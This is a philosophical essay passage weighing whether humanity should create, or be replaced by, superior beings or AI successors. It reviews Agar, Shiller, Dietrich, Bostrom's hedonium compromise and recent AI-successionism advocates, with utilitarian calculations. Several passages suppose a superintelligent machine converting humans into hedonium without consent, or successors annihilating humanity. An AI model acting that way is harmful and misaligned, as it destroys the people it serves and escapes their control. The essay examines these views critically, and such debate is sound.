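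It may be permissible to kill a few people to save a whole town, as in the case of the nuclear plant. But we don't let doctors perform lethal experiments on people, however great the benefit, though we do allow such experiments on rhesus monkeys. Agar calls the chance to gain a great benefit by sacrificing someone a "supreme opportunity", and asks why persons are protected from being sacrificed in this way.

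One explanation for why persons are protected is that they can reason about what to do. We would keep this ability, and the protection that goes with it, whoever else existed. The other explanation is that nobody has a higher status than we do, which would no longer be true once post-persons existed. Agar prefers the second explanation because beings of higher status are generally permitted to use those of lower status. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons could then experiment on us, and if they had descended from humans, we might be ideal models for studying their diseases. They would probably also find uses for our bodies that we can't imagine, as we have found uses for things that are worthless to apes.

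Agar doubts that we would get enough in return. If researchers find an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease by experimenting on monkeys, no doctor treats a sick monkey before a human patient. Likewise, we could expect to benefit from post-persons' research only after they had met all their own needs. Since we have no duty to create post-persons, Agar thinks we should avoid creating their needs. He compares the risk to climate change, which may justify cutting emissions even if the worst harms aren't certain.

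His examples don't support his explanation as well as he thinks. Neither carrots nor monkeys can reason about what to do in the way persons can, so we would expect them to be unprotected on either explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case where beings who can reason this way live alongside beings of higher status, and we have never encountered one.

An act-utilitarian like Smart thinks humans already lack this protection from being sacrificed. He would approve of a lethal experiment on one person if it did enough good and had no worse side effects. Creating superior beings wouldn't change his principles, but it might give him many more occasions to sacrifice a human. He can therefore share Agar's worry about the harm to humans without accepting the claim about status. He must then ask whether anything outweighs that harm.

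### Can the harm be outweighed?

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects to Agar's comparison with monkeys. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them. Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us, so the right comparison is with a world in which humans did to animals only what morality permits. If morality required us to compensate animals for the harms we caused them, they might be no worse off there than if we didn't exist.

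Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it left us worse off. He imagines a world with all the sentient animals that now exist but no persons, and a godlike observer who can add some. The persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it isn't at all clear that adding them would be wrong.

This case is of limited help to a sentientist utilitarian, because the observer should leave the animals alone if factory farms cause more misery than persons gain in happiness. But it helps correct for our point of view. Most of us are glad that persons exist, and we would think it odd if the observer asked only how their arrival would affect the sheep.

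Persson (2013) makes this complaint directly in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*, arguing that creating post-persons could be bad for us without being bad overall, because the benefits to them might outweigh our losses. In the numerical example, humans lose 40 units and superior beings gain 1,000, but Agar seems to consider only the human loss.

The complaint is decisive if we accept the total view, but Agar can reply that post-persons who never exist don't miss out on anything. His remark that we have no duty to create them suggests he thinks something like this. So he isn't simply biased, but his argument depends on a view about new lives that he doesn't defend.

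Douglas also has a reply that works even on many person-affecting views. Engineers could enhance existing people, who would benefit from becoming post-persons if they remained the same individuals. Suppose the well-being of 2 of the 10 humans rises from 10 to 100, while that of the other 8 falls from 10 to 6. The existing people gain 180 units and lose 32, so the change may be worthwhile even if we ignore anyone not yet born. This argument supports creating superhumans by enhancing existing people, but it does not support building machines from scratch.

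In *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, Rakić (2014) argues that we must create post-persons, provided that they are morally enhanced, meaning more inclined than we are to do what they believe they ought to do. He expects them to preserve us, because even ordinary people have qualms about wiping out some lower species, and because post-persons might be grateful to those who made them. He concludes that if they decided to annihilate us anyway, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to survive.

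That conclusion doesn't follow from his definition. A being that always does what it believes it ought to do can have terrible beliefs, as sincere fanatics show. A utilitarian would still want to know what good our annihilation would do. The prediction that post-persons would preserve us is also doubtful, since many species have gone extinct despite people's qualms about wiping them out.

### Replacement without killing

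Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should let our species die out by having fewer children or none, and use the resources to create artificial beings with better lives. He rules out force and suicide, so his proposal avoids most people's objection to replacing humanity, which is that it would involve killing everyone. He sees no reason why the last humans should be lonely, since they would have the company of their artificial successors.

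Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and to leave out our vices and the diseases of old age. He then argues for a principle of beneficence towards the future, under which we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist.

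Shiller's argument starts from a principle that most people accept, that we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small benefit to ourselves. For example, it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for profit. But our choices affect which people are born, so the wrong can't be that we make any particular person worse off. If one policy leads to a population with a welfare of 50 each, and another to a different population with 80 each, nobody in the first population would have been better off under the second policy. The first policy must be wrong because it leads to less welfare than we could have brought about. Shiller thinks this is equally a reason to raise welfare above what we had expected.

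Shiller raises two problems for the reply that we have a duty not to change the future's course for the worse, but none to change it for the better. The reply assumes that there is a course the future would take regardless of what we do, which he doubts when so much depends on our choice. He also points out that most major policies have both good and bad effects on later generations. If we had a strong reason to avoid the bad effects and none to bring about the good ones, we could hardly adopt any policy.

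Suppose the 10 humans from the earlier example will live out their lives in any case, and the next generation can be either 10 new humans with a welfare of 10 each or 20 superior beings with a welfare of 100 each. The superior beings are better by 1,900 units on the total view, and they are also better on the average view. A strict person-affecting view now gives no reason to prefer the new humans, since they don't exist yet either. The only objection it allows is to any harm the change does to those already alive. Replacement is still worse under the exclusive species ethics if that ethics counts future members of the species.

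The living might lose considerable welfare. Many people want children and grandchildren, and care what becomes of their language or their village. If giving this up lowered the welfare of each of the 10 humans from 10 to 7, they would lose 30 units in total. That is small compared with 1,900, but it is 30% of their welfare, and they might not consider it "comparatively low".

Shiller also accepts that people may have a right to decide for themselves whether to have natural children. If 99% of eight billion people decided against it, 80 million would remain, and at a growth rate of 1% a year their descendants would number eight billion again in under 500 years. Without force, replacement would need almost everyone's agreement in every generation. If agreement were less than unanimous, humans and machines would end up sharing the world.

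Shiller considers whether we should improve humans instead of creating artificial beings. He replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that didn't evolve to be easily repaired, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. Another objection is that our imperfections give our lives depth, though we don't teach our children to handle money badly for that reason. Shiller answers that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if we already had the right amount of misery.

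### Better robots

Dietrich's *Homo sapiens 2.0* bases the case for replacing humans on our behavior instead of our welfare. Dietrich argues that we have a duty to become better, which means recognizing that other beings matter as we do, but that evolution has limited how far we can go. It gave us strong preferences for our kin, our group and our chances of mating, and he blames these for much of our cruelty. He concludes that we should build machines that have our art, science and sympathy without these preferences, "and then exit stage left".

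His own examples make the limit look less fixed than he claims. He says that whole societies once considered slavery decent and that every nation has now outlawed it, although our genes have hardly changed in that time. He admits that people still practice it, but that is a reason to enforce the law. If the machines are as good as he expects, they could also help us behave better and protect others from us. A utilitarian would need to know what more our disappearance would achieve.

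Dietrich also needs the machines to be conscious, because he thinks sympathy is something one feels. He argues that because we are machines that are both intelligent and conscious, a machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly be conscious too. This is like arguing that because birds are machines that fly and have feathers, an airplane will have feathers. If he is wrong, the machines that replace us could behave impeccably and feel nothing.

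### Matter arranged for maximum pleasure

A hedonist who wants to replace us has no reason to prefer superior beings as our successors. In a footnote, Shiller finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much. Now suppose a superior being has a welfare of 100, and the matter and energy that support it could instead support 1,000 tiny minds that do nothing but feel steady bliss and have a welfare of 1 each. The tiny minds would have ten times the total welfare, so by the same reasoning the hedonist should replace the superior being too.

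The extreme case is "hedonium". *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defines it as the configuration of matter that maximizes pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains fall far short of this, so a machine that set out to maximize pleasure would have strong reasons to convert us into hedonium. Smart's millions of contented sheep were an early version of the idea, but advanced engineering might make hedonium possible.

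Häggström quotes a compromise from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Under it, we might allow almost the whole accessible universe to become hedonium, "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, so a total hedonist would give up about one part in a hundred billion of what he wanted.

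Whether a superintelligent machine would convert us without asking depends on what motivates it. Häggström considers whether hedonistic utilitarianism might be objectively true, and whether any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover this and act on it. If so, building such an agent would doom us, but he is skeptical that moral truth works this way. On Smart's non-cognitivist view, there is no such truth to discover, so a machine might be extremely intelligent and still not share our benevolence or Bentham's.

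Ideal utilitarians have good reason to object to hedonium, because it contains no knowledge, friendship or art. Quasi-ideal utilitarians may object too. If each blissful mind has an *x* of 1 but the quality of its pleasure is only 0.05, a thousand of them are worth 50 units on Mill's formula, while the superior being is worth 100. But both kinds of utilitarian might want superior beings to replace us, since those beings could have more of the higher goods than we do.

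### What would disappear with us

Some people think human life has a value that nothing else could replace, however happy or wise. One suggestion is that we add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do. If the human species itself had special value, he thinks a few small communities would be enough to preserve it. He also doubts that being a product of nature is an important virtue, and suspects that we appeal to it only because it is the one thing artificial beings can't have by definition.

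This is a fair reply to someone who values diversity in general, but people usually value particular things. A man who loves Welsh poetry isn't consoled to hear that machines will write a greater variety of poems in other languages. On the total view, his attachment counts only as part of his own welfare, and it stops counting once he and everyone who shares it are dead. An ideal utilitarian could add the existence of Welsh poetry to the list of things that are good in themselves, but would then have to say how much welfare it is worth.

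Successors needn't abandon everything we care about. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. Much of what we do, such as planting forests or trying to cure a disease, is more worthwhile if someone will be there to benefit. This reason for creating artificial beings has some weight even on a person-affecting view, because it concerns the lives of people who already exist. It favors successors who would understand our projects, and doesn't support creating hedonium.

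### The recent debate on succession

People in the AI industry now argue about replacement as a practical question. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium, held in New York in September 2025, on how to create a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. When former congressman Brad Carson said there that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, the organizer, Dan Faggella, told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed, according to the article.

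The dispute predates the symposium. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts how, in 2015, the Google cofounder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that he was pro-human. Page's accusation is a reasonable criticism of someone who would ignore a conscious machine's welfare, but a sentientist can also oppose replacement. He may doubt that the machines would feel anything, or think that replacing humans would harm existing people too much.

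Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on reinforcement learning, maintains that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we shouldn't resist it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Everyone's death is inevitable, but we still have good reason to delay it and to care how it happens. If succession can't be prevented, a utilitarian will want to influence when it comes and whether the successors are happy.

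*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and people can relieve the tension by seeing our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well be true of some supporters, but it doesn't refute Shiller's argument, just as fear of death doesn't refute the case against replacement, though both sides have reason to check their premises.

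The word "worthy" most needs checking. An AI can be impressive even if it feels nothing, and few people would think its knowledge could make up for the loss of every being capable of enjoyment.

### Waiting until we know more

Let *p* be the probability that the superior beings would be conscious. In the original example, a total utilitarian expects 100 units from humans alone, 60 + 1,000*p* from sharing and 2,000*p* from replacement. Replacement is best if *p* is above 6%, so he would replace humanity even if he thought there was a 90% chance that nobody would feel anything afterwards.

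This calculation leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the future will last 1,000 generations, humans have a total welfare of 100 per generation, conscious machines would have 2,000, and ten generations of research would settle whether the machines are conscious. If we replace humanity now, the expected total is 2,000,000*p*. If we wait, the first ten generations yield 1,000. The remaining 990 yield 1,980,000 if the machines turn out to be conscious and replace us, or 99,000 if they don't and we keep the humans.

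Waiting has the higher expected total unless *p* is above about 84%. If the future will last a million generations, that threshold rises to about 99.98%. An enormous future makes replacement attractive to a total utilitarian, but it also makes hurrying reckless, because the longer the future, the smaller the share of it that waiting uses up and the more we could lose through an irreversible mistake. Research might never settle the question, though, and a total utilitarian can't wait indefinitely.

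The successors might also be conscious and miserable. If there is an even chance that 20 superior beings will have a welfare of 100 or −100 each, the expected total is zero, and keeping the humans is better. Designers might mistake the successors' trained behavior for happiness. If humans were still around, they could perhaps find and correct the error.

Smart also warns against sacrificing the present for the future. He accepts that it would be right to cause misery and death to tens of millions if we knew this would save hundreds of millions from worse and there was no other way. He compares this to a commander who sacrifices a patrol to save a company. But he thinks we almost never know such things. He asks whether Bentham or Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation, and concludes that because the future is so hard to foresee, only a madman would sacrifice the present "in a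 big way" for its sake. He adds that atrocities brutalize the people who order them and carry them out.

This is a strong reason against killing humans to make room for superior beings, and a much weaker one against Shiller's proposal, which asks the living for a smaller sacrifice. But ending the human race, however gently, is one of the few acts whose distant effects we can't expect to fade. Smart's example is Adam and Eve deciding whether to have children. For most couples, the remote consequences of that decision roughly cancel out, because other people will have descendants if they don't, but Adam and Eve are choosing between the end of the human race and perhaps a limitless succession of happy descendants. The last people to decide whether humanity continues would be in the same position, except that they might have machines to replace their children and would have to be right about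 what those machines feel.
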